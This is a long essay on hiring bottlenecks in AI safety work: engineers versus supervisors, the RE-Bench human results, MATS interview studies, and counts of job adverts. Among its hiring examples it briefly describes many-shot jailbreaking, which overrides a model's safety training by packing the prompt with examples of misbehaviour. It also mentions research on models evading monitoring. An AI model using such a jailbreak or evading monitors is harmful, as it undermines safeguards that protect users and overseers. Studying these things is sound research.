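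Most mistakes in a large system happen where parts written by different people meet. Wen and colleagues found an example in the training of another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When engineers split a model across processors, each processor calculates part of the gradient and the software adds the parts together. For one set of weights, the software did this addition twice. With the model split eight ways, those weights received eight times the correct gradient, and the loss still fell. Seeing the mistake requires knowing that the parts had already been added earlier in the chain. Of the 61 problems, 27 were in other software that the frameworks depended on, so an engineer who understood only the framework could not have traced them to their source.

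MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 for a second report. The skills the interviewees found lacking included navigating large production codebases, quickly understanding existing infrastructure, and being able to "code appropriately for different time horizons", which means judging how long a piece of code has to last and how carefully to write it.

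Hughes and Perez, in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, describe that judgement as a switch between two ways of working. In "de-risk mode", where Perez spends about 75% of the time, the engineer tests an idea quickly with rough code in a notebook, a document that runs snippets of code one at a time. It took about 50 lines to try out many-shot jailbreaking, which gets past a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of the model misbehaving. If the idea works and needs a lot of computing power, the team moves to "extended project mode". It rewrites and organises the code, adds tests and reviews every change, because a bug at that stage can mean an expensive rerun. Hughes and Perez note that the rewriting itself often exposes bugs, since people run notebook snippets out of order and get results that depend on steps they have forgotten.

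In its 2024 advert, *Machine Learning Research Engineer/Scientist*, METR asked for people who knew which parts of a pipeline had to be good because others would reuse them. An engineer can misjudge this by spending two weeks on elegant code for a question that needed an afternoon, or by running a year-long project on notebooks that only their author understands.

A new hire with a strong command of a codebase gets a first useful change accepted quickly and rarely leaves work that colleagues have to repair. Anyone can check this for open-source software, but only colleagues can check it for code inside frontier labs.

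Command of a large codebase also matters more to some employers than to others. MATS Research distinguishes research roles at frontier labs, where people test new safety ideas, from implementation roles, where engineers build those ideas into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Implementation roles need senior software skills that usually take years in industry to develop, and labs fill many of these roles with their existing engineers. A small non-profit may not have a codebase large enough to require this skill.

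### The three skills in working days

An invented example gives a rough idea of each skill's value. A project needs 20 experiments, run one after another. One engineer takes two days for each, and another takes one day. In some versions of the project, a silent bug ruins ten of the experiments, and the engineer has to repeat them after the team discovers the bug at the end.

| | No silent bug | Silent bug spoils 10 runs |
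|---|---|---|
| Two days per experiment | 40 working days | 60 working days |
| One day per experiment | 20 working days | 30 working days |

Total time is the number of days per experiment multiplied by the number of runs, including repeats. The bug increases the total by half whatever the engineer's speed, adding 20 days for the slower engineer and 10 for the faster one.

The table assumes that someone finds the bug. In that case speed seems to matter more than care, because the fast engineer with a bug finishes ten days before the slow engineer without one. If nobody finds the bug, the fast engineer reports after 20 days, half the results are wrong, and the team plans its next project around them.

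When the bug is found also matters. Suppose each engineer spends half a day at the start writing a check that catches the bug in the first run it spoils. The fast engineer then repeats one experiment and finishes in 21.5 days instead of 30, saving 8.5 days. The slow engineer finishes in 42.5 days instead of 60, saving 17.5.

The days per experiment in the table already reflect command of the codebase. If the slower engineer spends one day of every two finding where to make a change, learning the codebase would make them as fast as the other engineer. It would do little for an engineer whose experiments are slow because each run takes two days on the processors.

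### How employers describe the standard

Jones's test was to add a feature to a major machine-learning library, such as PyTorch, or fix a serious bug in one. This was very close to the daily work of Anthropic's engineers. Someone who could get a change accepted by PyTorch could probably get one accepted inside Anthropic.

This test is a good measure of codebase command because the library is large, strangers wrote it, and its maintainers will reject bad work. Anyone can try it without applying for a job. But it allows a few weeks for one change, so it hardly tests experiment speed, and fixing a known bug doesn't show whether someone would have noticed that something was wrong. Jones also tested people met in person by asking for their thoughts on AI and the future and looking for a considered answer.

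When a reader commented on the specification, Jones replied that it was too broad on purpose. Jones and several other engineers in AI safety had tried seriously to define great software engineering, but ended up "missing the forest for the trees". They were looking for skills that are hard to write down, and the library question was the best description they had found.

The admission makes the claimed shortage harder to check, though many crafts have standards that experts recognise more easily than they define. Degrees don't help much either. Jones once looked into the backgrounds of 24 technical staff at Anthropic and found that 12 had doctorates, nine in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in machine learning. Among the rest, the largest group had studied computer science, and one person's qualification was a GED, an American alternative to a high-school diploma. Jones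 thought Anthropic was unusual in this respect.

By 2026 METR had written a more detailed specification, with separate lists of skills for research science, research execution and software engineering. Research science means knowing the literature, turning a confusing question into a useful proposal and writing good papers. Research execution means knowing how machine-learning projects tend to succeed and fail, working fast and handling several things at once. Software engineering means balancing quick prototypes against systems that others can maintain, and leading large projects from idea to delivery. METR did not expect every applicant to have all three sets of skills, and thought a narrowly focused researcher might do little software engineering.

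Separating the skills let METR weight them differently. In mid-2026 it was hiring mainly for a team that improves and runs its evaluations, and it told applicants that execution and software engineering mattered much more on that team than research science.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* gives a composite profile of the experienced engineer these organisations, each with fewer than 50 staff, wanted to hire. This engineer can make good decisions about the design of complex systems, including large codebases, and has written high-quality code somewhere demanding, such as a big technology company or a fast-growing start-up. They can also help a junior colleague fix a tricky bug and turn vague requirements into a working system. BlueDot, which runs courses for people entering the field, presents the profile as illustrative and ends the page by recommending its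 own course, so the profile is weak evidence about any particular employer.

In its *Senior Research Engineer* advert, the non-profit FAR.AI also asks for a record of mentoring other engineers or scientists, along with significant software experience and fluent Python. Redwood Research's *Member of Technical Staff* advert instead describes the problems it needs people to solve: running many AI agents in parallel, each in its own isolated container, and running machine-learning experiments efficiently at "moderate scale".

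None of these employers explicitly asks for someone who notices when a plausible result is wrong. METR comes closest, wanting people who reliably notice "important but subtle methodological limitations", but it lists this under research science. In its 2024 advert, METR asked for engineers who could get reliable results quickly. Employers may take the skill for granted, or find it too hard to judge from an application.

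### RE-Bench: an attempt at measurement

In November 2024 METR released RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks for comparing AI agents with people, to learn how close AI was to automating AI research. The AI scores are long out of date, but the human results are still useful because they show how experts did on the same tasks under similar conditions. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Neev Parikh, a member of METR's technical staff, explained how the tasks worked in *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded that December.

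| Aim | Task |
|---|---|
| Make code faster | Write low-level code that computes a given function as fast as possible on a graphics processor |
| Make code faster | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing the result |
| Reduce a model's loss | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a run five times larger than any allowed |
| Reduce a model's loss | Build a language model without division, exponentiation and other standard functions |
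| Reduce a model's loss | Repair a model whose stored representations of words are scrambled, with a smaller intact model for reference |
| Improve a model's answers | Train GPT-2 to answer questions better, using reinforcement learning |
| Improve a model's answers | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust, by improving its prompts and the code around it |

Each task came with a working but mediocre solution, which scored 0. A score of 1 meant matching the task's author, who had usually spent several days on it, perhaps a week. Scores in between were roughly proportional, so if the author had halved a program's running time, a participant who cut it by a quarter scored about 0.5. Some participants scored above 1.

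The participants were professional contacts of METR's staff, including engineers with experience at frontier labs, graduate students from leading programmes, contractors hired online, and applicants for METR's own jobs who had passed earlier rounds. METR gave participants tasks that suited their experience and let them use the internet and language models. According to Parikh, the average score after eight hours was somewhat above 0.6.

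That average covered a wide range of scores. METR repeatedly drew groups of two, four or eight attempts at a task, kept the best score in each group, and averaged the results. The average rose substantially as the groups grew, which would not have happened if the experts had all done equally well. The best performers generally came from METR's professional contacts, and the contractors tended to do slightly worse. Parikh thought the best engineers in the world would do better still, perhaps substantially, but METR didn't have access to many of them.

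The experts differed a lot in what they achieved in a day, as employers who talk about "great" engineers would expect. But there were only 71 attempts across seven tasks, about ten per task, and most people made just one attempt. A low score might therefore mean a weaker engineer, a bad day or an unlucky first idea, and there is too little data to tell which.

The experts made little measurable progress in the first two hours, which Parikh attributed to reading, research and getting to know the problem. After that, their scores climbed quickly. An employer who had given them the same tasks with a two-hour limit would have learned very little about who was good. This is a reason not to put much weight on short timed tests, at least for work of this kind.

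RE-Bench tests debugging only partly. Participants could check their score at any time, so they soon found out if a change made things worse, and the person repairing the scrambled model knew from the start that it was broken. METR provided the scores so that people and AI agents could measure their progress, but real research has no command that returns a score, which makes silent bugs dangerous.

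The tasks barely tested command of a large codebase. They were self-contained, with at most eight processors each, and nobody had to work around colleagues' code or get their approval for a change. METR didn't record the participants' screens, partly because some might have objected, so the results can't show whether the best scorers wrote code faster, chose better experiments or made fewer mistakes.

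A fairer test of codebase skill would have to take place inside a large shared system. MATS Research has suggested something close to this, in which trainees would get access to a large model codebase and a shared computing cluster and contribute through pull requests. That would still not test for independence, which its interviewees cared about. They said that three months on a research project was often too short to tell people who could work independently from those who did well only under close supervision.

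## The case that research leads and supervisors are scarcer

Employers care whether a new engineer can work alone because supervision takes senior researchers' time away from their own work, and employers can't quickly get more of that time. If it is the scarce resource, then engineers are not the bottleneck, and AI safety has plenty of people who would like to run experiments but too few who can direct them.

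### How a shortage of supervisors keeps engineers out

MATS makes this argument in its report on interviews from the end of 2025. Even where money is available, a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the mentoring gets worse, and an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm the few seniors it has. Employers therefore avoid training people and hire those who can be useful immediately with little oversight. They also can't risk a bad hire, so they put more weight on a recommendation from a trusted colleague than on degrees, interviews or publications.

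Some invented figures show how strongly this affects hiring. A junior engineer needs 2.5 hours of a senior researcher's supervision a week and finishes 0.8 projects a month, while an experienced engineer needs half an hour and finishes 1. By output alone, the junior is 80% as good. But if supervision is the limit, the employer should compare monthly projects per weekly hour of supervision, which is 0.32 for the junior and 2 for the experienced engineer, a sixfold difference. The employer can then sensibly reject a capable applicant, who will find the decision baffling.

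Fast growth makes the problem worse. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling every year and FAR.AI was doubling. A team of 33 in which three managers each have ten reports would need six more managers to triple in a year at the same ratio. It would have to promote one in five of its current non-managers or find the six among its 66 new hires. Kidd said that the main constraint on organisations growing this fast is finding candidates who justify the extra management and can soon take some of it on. He thought this was why many people with a moderate amount of retraining could not get hired.

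The ratio of reports to managers is not fixed, however. According to Kidd, managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 reports, and he believed one person on Anthropic's team had 18. Giving each of 18 people an hour a week would take 18 hours, which is a lot but evidently possible. MATS also found that some large organisations clearly had room for more staff but were limited by internal headcount rules.

### What employers told MATS in 2024

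MATS began its 2024 report to test a claim it kept hearing, that AI safety was mainly short of research leadership. Its early enquiries suggested this was "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations that wanted more leadership time, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas. Most smaller organisations had formed around a founder's vision or found senior advisers early, and had plenty to work on.

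MATS widened the project and held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. All spoke anonymously, and MATS published what it took to be their shared view without attributing answers to individuals or employers.

In *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano and Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, originate new research agendas by linking theory and experiment. They can design and run experiments, but they choose them based on a theoretical picture that often takes a long time to build. Iterators are fast experimenters, typified by Perez, and MATS also counted Neel Nanda and Chris Olah among them. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but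 are best at managing people and projects, or at communicating. MATS warned that the types blur as people gain experience.

| Employer | Ranking in 2024 | What lay behind the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators above Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators above machine-learning engineers | Founders had ideas and needed people to pursue them |
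| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers above Iterators | Growing teams needed people to manage staff and projects |
| Independent research | Iterators above Connectors | Funders preferred work on established directions to new agendas |

Connectors were in little demand almost everywhere. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, the interviewee said there were many around who didn't have very good ideas. Academics rated Connectors more highly than labs and small organisations did, but academics too wanted Iterators most.

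The report ranked Iterators first overall, and only the growing organisations put managers first. But one of the report's co-authors, answering comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, said many interviewees had wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The co-author thought each research agenda could probably take on more than 100 Iterators "if not for managerial bottlenecks and, to a lesser extent, funding constraints".

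The same person estimated that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, because one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators and is responsible for about half of what the team produces. This holds only if the organisation couldn't have taken those people on otherwise, and can find them once the manager arrives. If the estimate is right, an employer that has run out of supervision gains more from its next manager than from its next Iterator, though it will need many more Iterators in total. According to Kidd, MATS asked its interviewees what they needed. An employer short of supervision could truthfully answer either managers or Iterators, and the ranking doesn't show whether interviewees meant their most valuable next hire or the role they needed most of.

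Managers may also be easier to find. MATS thought that Amplifiers were in good supply in the wider labour market, and employers often successfully hired people with little previous exposure to AI safety, whereas Iterators from outside could need six months or more of extra training. Still, too few managers were arriving from other fields and too few technical staff were moving into management to meet demand. The co-author expected that an employer badly short of managers would lower its requirements, as Google DeepMind had done by separating "People Managers" from "Research Leads". That split works only up to a point, because a people manager with no research background can't tell a junior that a result is wrong.

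### What they said at the end of 2025

John Teichman of MATS conducted all 23 interviews for the follow-up study, analysed them and wrote the report. The interviewees came from frontier labs, non-profits, companies, think tanks and governments, and MATS chose the organisations based on its own knowledge of the field. Teichman called the result "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

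Teichman found a shortage of senior people, but also that technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators. Both findings make sense if the Iterators employers want hardly need supervising, since an organisation with no spare supervision shouldn't want more people to supervise. Teichman's interviewees did describe someone like this, an experienced person who could set a research agenda, work autonomously and contribute straight away. They considered research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth doing, perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

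Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, because they thought AI would do more of the daily work of running experiments. In 2024, few organisations had much interest in hiring Connectors. Teichman added in a comment that labs still wanted Iterators, but now wanted something more like a "Connector/Iterator", or at least an Iterator with exceptional research taste.

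This forecast deserves little weight. The 2024 interviewees also predicted future needs, and their predictions didn't point in a consistent direction. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis had shifted. He suggested looking again in two years.

The two studies also don't establish a reliable trend, because the interviewees, the interviewer and perhaps the questions were different. In 2024 MATS thought the claim about research leadership was partly true, and by the end of 2025 it called the scarcity of senior supervisors a major bottleneck for technical organisations. A real change is plausible, since the field grew in between and many more juniors arrived.

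### Is an Iterator a research engineer?

These studies may support the claim that engineers are the scarcest hire, depending on whether Iterators count as engineers. MATS treated the two as separate groups when it reported that small organisations wanted Iterators more than machine-learning engineers. It didn't define the engineers or explain why they ranked lower. But elsewhere in the report, it wrote that Iterators had often proved themselves as highly productive engineers before entering AI safety.

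A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the report undervalued research engineers. The co-author who had estimated a manager's value replied that research engineer was "a pretty Iterator-specced role", though with different technical requirements. The co-author also guessed that fellows who worked on evaluations or demonstrations could later become strong research engineers.

Kidd has drawn a sharper distinction between Iterators and engineers. In the January 2026 interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, suggested that Iterators were essentially machine-learning engineers, and Kidd corrected this to "Scientists and engineers". Kidd had already made a similar point to Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, who passed on a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd answered that an Iterator doesn't simply carry out tasks, but has strong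 research taste and a good deal of freedom within an established line of research. He gave the example of his own doctorate in quantum physics, in which he formed and tested new hypotheses without inventing a new kind of physics.

If Iterators are research engineers, the 2024 rankings strongly support the claim that engineers are a hiring bottleneck. Iterators rank first at frontier labs, at the smallest organisations and in independent research, and second at organisations with 10 to 30 staff. In the 2025 study, technical employers still preferred them.

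If Iterators are counted separately from engineers, almost all of this support disappears. Engineers then appear in only one of the four rankings, where they lose. The 2025 study would support the case for engineers only through its remarks on scarce software skills and on the senior engineers who build safety work into products at the labs.

The truth is probably in between, because research engineers and Iterators overlap. Both build and run experiments, but Iterators also decide what to run next, as many but not all research engineers do. The studies are good evidence that employers wanted people who could run experiments and decide what to run next, but poor evidence of a shortage of engineers who need someone else to choose their experiments. The small organisations' ranking suggests that such engineers were in less demand.

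### Managers, executives and founders

BlueDot reached a similar conclusion after talking to more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. The main difficulty was finding people who cared deeply about AI risk and could own and lead work without much help. BlueDot wanted these qualities beyond engineering too, and drew up profiles of a research lead, a communications lead and a policy lead. It gave no reason for the preference, so its finding is compatible with a shortage of supervisors but doesn't confirm one. Employers with fewer than 50 staff might want independent people because each person has to do many kinds of work.

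80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research management as a "substantial bottleneck". The job requires some familiarity with safety research, management experience and people skills, and those who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. The article adds that good research managers needn't be great researchers, and that project managers and executive coaches could do the job well. It also calls for executives who have managed and expanded a team of 30 or more, even those with little direct experience of AI, and for more mid-career staff in general.

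If an executive coach can do the job, this shortage is very different from the one Teichman described, because it arises from people's career preferences and employers could reduce it by recruiting elsewhere. A coach can keep a project on schedule and help a researcher who is stuck or unhappy, which frees some of a senior researcher's time. But somebody still has to judge the experiments, and by Teichman's account the people who can do that are the scarce ones. Kidd described the harder version of the role to Labenz as trying to "hit two bullseyes", because employers want excellent people managers who also have research experience.

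Kidd has argued that founders are scarce too. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he estimated that applications from would-be MATS mentors were growing by 50% a year, but the number of working researchers by only 25%, which is about sixfold growth over eight years. He wanted the field to grow 10 to 100 times in that period, which would need annual growth of roughly 33% to 78%. He concluded that "training programs and founders are the primary constraints", since new organisations create places that existing ones can't. He also thought the field discouraged founders by giving researchers higher status and often better pay.

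Kidd admitted that the post contained "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would have liked, and that he had a conflict of interest as a founder himself. One critic replied that anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join a large employer such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which could hire many people. Another thought founders' influence was easy to overestimate, because it is hard to keep other people working on the right problem.

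New organisations also need supervisors. By Kidd's own account, many successful founders in AI safety do research-heavy jobs. A senior researcher who leaves a lab to start a non-profit creates new posts but takes supervision away from the lab. A new organisation relieves the shortage only when it brings in leaders who would otherwise have been outside the field, or prompts a researcher with no reports to take some on.

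Interviews with existing employers can't settle whether founders are scarce. A reader of the 2024 report remarked that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of published material on hiring and found no solid evidence that AI safety had too few founders. Zurek guessed that the field could use more founders, but that it might instead have enough potential founders and too little support for them.

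### One organisation behind most of the evidence

Much of the case that supervisors and managers are scarcer comes from MATS, and much of that from Kidd. He scoped, managed and edited the 2024 report and gave direction on the next one. 80,000 Hours based its list on a conversation with him, although it said his views matched what it was hearing from other leaders. Zurek also found senior mentors scarce, but warned that the review relied heavily on Kidd and MATS outside its section on grantmaking, and Kidd had commented on the draft. BlueDot's conversations are the main separate source.

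MATS has a financial interest in finding that mentors are scarce, because it runs a mentorship programme and asked for donations at the end of both reports. Its alumni work at nearly every AI safety organisation, so some interviewees had probably formed their view of junior researchers partly from people MATS had trained. But MATS found the claim about research leadership only partly true, and it reported that its own programme was attracting too many inexperienced would-be Connectors for the jobs available.

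Anonymity let interviewees be frank, but it also stops readers from checking how many people each ranking is based on, and MATS published no breakdown. If the 31 interviews were spread evenly over frontier labs, small organisations, growing ones, academia and funders, there would be about six for each, and they also had to cover policy experts and social scientists. With so few interviews per group, a single persuasive interviewee could have changed the order of a ranking.

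Kidd's statements also vary with the question. Over a few months he called founders and training programmes the primary constraints, told Haimes that mentorship was "the main bottleneck in AI safety", and told Labenz that everyone still most wanted to hire Iterators. He expected Amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two. These claims can't all identify the bottleneck in the strict sense, but they could all be true, since employers can want Iterators most while the field lacks the mentors to take them on and needs founders to create more places.

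### Senior people who are also engineers

Defenders of the engineer claim can reply that many of the missing supervisors are engineers with good judgment. The lead version of BlueDot's engineering profile describes someone who has built up and led engineering teams. Anthropic's interpretability team struggled in 2024 to find a manager, a role open to people with a background in either research or engineering. Perez, the model Iterator, now supervises other people's experiments. According to Kidd, the best MATS alumni have become mentors, and some run teams at the labs. MATS favoured Iterators in its selection partly because it expected them to fit roles meant for Connectors once they had enough experience.

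On this account, an employer who reports a shortage of great engineers and one who reports a shortage of senior people may be trying to fill the same job. Jones's 2021 claim would still hold if "great" included the ability to direct other people's work as well as one's own. This reading would also explain why employers keep asking for Iterators but reject so many of them.

The reply doesn't apply to the project managers and executives that 80,000 Hours wanted, who need not write any code. Long experience in software also doesn't teach someone which safety experiments are worth running. Kidd told Haimes that he had read widely on how to develop research taste and had found no solid method beyond forming many hypotheses and seeing which ones worked. A senior engineer from a technology company may match BlueDot's profile exactly and still lack a recommendation from a known safety researcher,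 which Teichman's interviewees trusted most.

Training more engineers would therefore relieve the shortage slowly. New engineers need scarce supervision for at least their first few months. They add to the shortage until they can work alone, and they reduce it only if they go on to supervise others.

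## Whether engineers are still the hire employers most often name

Calling engineers the "most cited" bottleneck is a claim about frequency, so counting how often employers name them is a fair way to test it, even if those employers are wrong about what limits their work. The difficulty is deciding what to count. Jones wrote in 2021 that Anthropic was short of engineers, meaning that the shortage limited how much work got done. A job advert isn't evidence of that kind of limit, because an employer may advertise any role it can afford. An employer's statement that a role is hard to fill falls somewhere between the two.

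### What employers said in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind has a team that works on severe harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In a February 2025 recruitment post, the team wrote that "by far our biggest resource bottleneck is people". Rohin Shah, who leads the team, estimated that increasing staff by any amount up to 25% would have about ten times the impact of the same percentage increase in computing power. If the team grew faster than that, the last people to join might do more harm than good.

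This is a bottleneck claim in the strict sense, but Shah was comparing people with processors, not engineers with scientists. The team planned to hire mostly engineers in its first batch and expected a more even split later in the year. Supervision doesn't seem to have been the tighter limit, because about ten team members had supervised some 50 outside researchers over the previous year, and a team with no time to spare would probably have cut that work first.

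In December 2025 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Shah which roles were hardest to fill. Shah described someone who wants to "do the obvious thing and land it" instead of finding the ideal solution and writing a paper about it. In practice, the team now put more weight on software engineering, relative to machine-learning research, than it had one or two years earlier. Research taste still mattered, partly because someone has to build good tests of what the team implements.

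Shah's reason was how Google builds Gemini, its main model. Gemini is a single set of weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly and handling many languages. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse on any of the other requirements, so whoever makes the change has to check them too.

That explains why implementation is hard, but it also raises doubt about whether more engineers would speed it up. Shah said Google DeepMind could do many things to improve safety but only a few at any given time, because each takes so long. If the limit is how many changes Gemini's developers can absorb, another engineer would only add to the changes waiting to be made. Shah didn't say how much of the delay was due to understaffing.

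Apollo Research made a similar complaint in 2026 about its work on monitoring AI agents, where it saw many easy gains and little time: "Our main blocker is having more hands on deck." It is unclear from the nine posts it advertised which kind of staff it meant. Four were for Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents for other organisations, and they included a product security engineer and an engineering manager. The three research posts were for a research scientist, a security and control researcher, and a "red team" engineer, who attacks monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. The last two were for protecting Apollo itself. Six of the nine titles contained "engineer" or "engineering", and none was "research engineer".

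Apollo still wanted research engineers, though. In December 2025 Apollo Research (2025) listed research scientists and engineers first, above several software engineers, a national security specialist and its first full-time lawyer. In spring 2026 it was still advertising a combined post, *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*. But it now had a product in use at many organisations, which required other kinds of engineer.

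METR changed its job titles and its priorities within about a year. In April 2025 it had separate vacancies for a machine-learning research engineer, a machine-learning researcher and a software engineer. It later advertised a joint post, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, with a $21,000 referral bonus. Applicants had to be able to write a quick data-analysis script, while tidy contributions to shared code earned only "bonus points".

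When METR merged its researcher posts in March 2026, it also included people who had applied to lead a research team. At the time it wanted researchers for two teams, one measuring what models can do and the other studying how well they evade monitoring. A third team, on whether models would choose to cause harm, needed a leader before it could hire anyone else. By June METR had marked the capabilities team as "currently paused" and was mainly hiring people to run its evaluations.

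METR's advert for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes a research engineer without using that title. METR required software engineering, speed, and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in transcripts. Research taste was a "nice to have". METR said it wanted to run far more evaluations than in the past, so that regulators could eventually build them into their rules. This suggests that a lack of capacity limits METR's output, but METR did not blame a lack of applicants.

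The other main employers mostly just advertised:

- Anthropic sought people who would call themselves "both a scientist and an engineer" in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). Its interpretability team had no vacancies for managers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* (2026), but was "actively growing" its research engineers and scientists. Two years earlier a member of that team had expected a lack of managers to limit its growth, so that shortage may have eased.
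- OpenAI used the title "Researcher" for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) and again for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*. For the first, OpenAI wanted "strong engineering execution" from people who could turn vague ideas into reliable experiments and training pipelines.
- Britain's AI Security Institute advertised joint posts, including the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, alongside a plain engineering one, *Research Engineer – Societal Impacts*. A team leader there recommended the work for its impact (Bloom, in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*) and said nothing about a shortage.
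- Redwood had five vacancies in late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* page: an empirical researcher, a researcher on conceptual reasoning, technical staff, an IT administrator and a head of people operations. Redwood Research expects machine-learning and software experience in all its technical roles.
- FAR.AI wanted someone to set a research agenda and build a team around it while still writing code, in FAR.AI's *Research Lead* (2026).

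### Counting the statements

Each row of the table is a dated public statement by an employer, or by someone who worked there, about its own hiring. "Limits output" means the speaker said that a lack of these people, or of what they would provide, was holding back the organisation's work, or predicted that it would. A notice that made claims of different strength about different roles has a row for each claim. Similar adverts from one employer in the same season share a row. The only early entry not described above is from 2022, when DeepMind advertised for research scientists and research engineers on two alignment teams.

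| Employer | Date | Role named | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Oct 2021 | People who can lead, carry out and choose research projects | Limits output (forecast) |
| Anthropic | Nov 2021 | Engineers | Limits output |
| Cohere (employee) | After Nov 2021 | Engineers | Limits output |
| Redwood Research | Nov 2021 | Generalist, then research and engineering staff | Advertising |
| Redwood Research | Spring 2022 | Operations staff | Advertising |
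| DeepMind | 2022 | Research scientists and engineers | Advertising |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Research scientists and engineers | Limits output |
| METR | 2023–24 | Manager for contractors who give feedback on AI agents | Limits output |
| METR | 2023–24 | Engineering lead, senior software engineer | Advertising |
| Anthropic (interpretability) | Apr 2024 | Research engineers | Limits output |
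| Anthropic (interpretability) | 2024 | Research manager | Limits output (forecast) |
| OpenAI | Jul 2024 | Research engineers and scientists | Advertising |
| Google DeepMind | Feb 2025 | People in general, engineers first | Limits output |
| METR | Apr 2025 | Research engineer, researchers, software engineer | Advertising |
| Google DeepMind | Dec 2025 | Implementers, with more software engineering | Hard to fill |
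| Apollo Research | Dec 2025 | Research scientists and engineers, then others | Advertising |
| METR | Mar 2026 | Member of technical staff, research team lead | Advertising |
| Apollo Research | Spring 2026 | Research scientist/engineer | Advertising |
| Anthropic (interpretability) | Apr 2026 | Research engineers and scientists | Advertising |
| FAR.AI | Apr 2026 | Research lead | Advertising |
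| OpenAI | May 2026 | Researcher | Advertising |
| Anthropic (alignment) | Jun 2026 | Research engineer/scientist | Advertising |
| AI Security Institute | Jun–Sep 2026 | Research engineer, research engineer/scientist | Advertising |
| Google DeepMind | Jul 2026 | Member of technical staff, also listed as research engineer | Advertising |
| Apollo Research | 2026 | "More hands" for monitoring research | Limits output |
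| METR | 2026 | Member of technical staff to run evaluations | Advertising |
| Redwood Research | Late 2026 | Empirical researcher, technical staff, others | Advertising |

Ten of the 27 rows go beyond advertising. In four of those, the speaker singled out engineers or engineering: Anthropic twice, the Cohere employee, and Shah in December 2025. Three more were about technical staff in general, two about managers, and one about Redwood's rare combination of skills. Nobody singled out scientists. Counting only these ten, employers have named engineers most often, by a small margin. Two of the four statements about engineers came from Anthropic, and the Cohere employee was replying to the earlier one, Jones's post.

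Engineers don't have even that lead in the 17 adverts. Nine name both engineers and researchers or scientists, two name only engineers, two name only researchers, and four name neither. If each advert counts as a citation, engineers and researchers are level at 11 each.

The table is a lopsided sample. It leaves out 80,000 Hours' claims about other people's hiring, and it leaves out MATS's interviews because the interviewees were anonymous. Employers take adverts down once they fill the post, which is probably why 2026 has ten entries and 2022 has two. Organisations that write long, candid recruitment posts also appear more often. OpenAI has no strong statement in the table, which may reflect how it recruits more than what it needs.

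### The demand for security staff

Job listings provide far larger samples. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses the AI safety and security posts that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. 80,000 Hours tags each post with the main skills it calls for, often more than one.

Of the 645 posts at AI companies, 48.7% were tagged information security, which at a lab includes stopping thieves from copying its models. Software engineering came next with 39.2%, then research with 37.1%. Anthropic accounted for 253 of these posts, but its shares were close to those of the whole group, so the result is not due to Anthropic alone.

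The nearest thing to a research engineer in this data is a post tagged as both research and software engineering. The companies had 111 of these, 17.2% of their total, compared with 314 security posts. The combination was a little more common at the AI Security Institute (20.9%) and much less common at non-profits (9.8%). About half of the companies' software-engineering posts were also tagged as security, so some of the apparent demand for software engineers was for people who protect systems and may never run a safety experiment.

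Zurek reused the security figure in the spring 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so the two sources are not independent evidence. The figure also depends on which jobs 80,000 Hours chooses to list. If the organization lists most security jobs at a lab but only the research jobs that relate to safety, security will take up a large share of its job board regardless of which roles labs find hardest to fill.

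The analysis counts a post that attracts five excellent applicants in a week the same as one that stays open for a year. Some posts appeared more than once, and others covered several vacancies. Zurek expected senior jobs to be badly under-represented, and 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* had reached the same view. Employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with many years' experience, but they may not advertise such roles. The analysis also pools three years of posts, so it can't show whether demand for engineers rose or fell.

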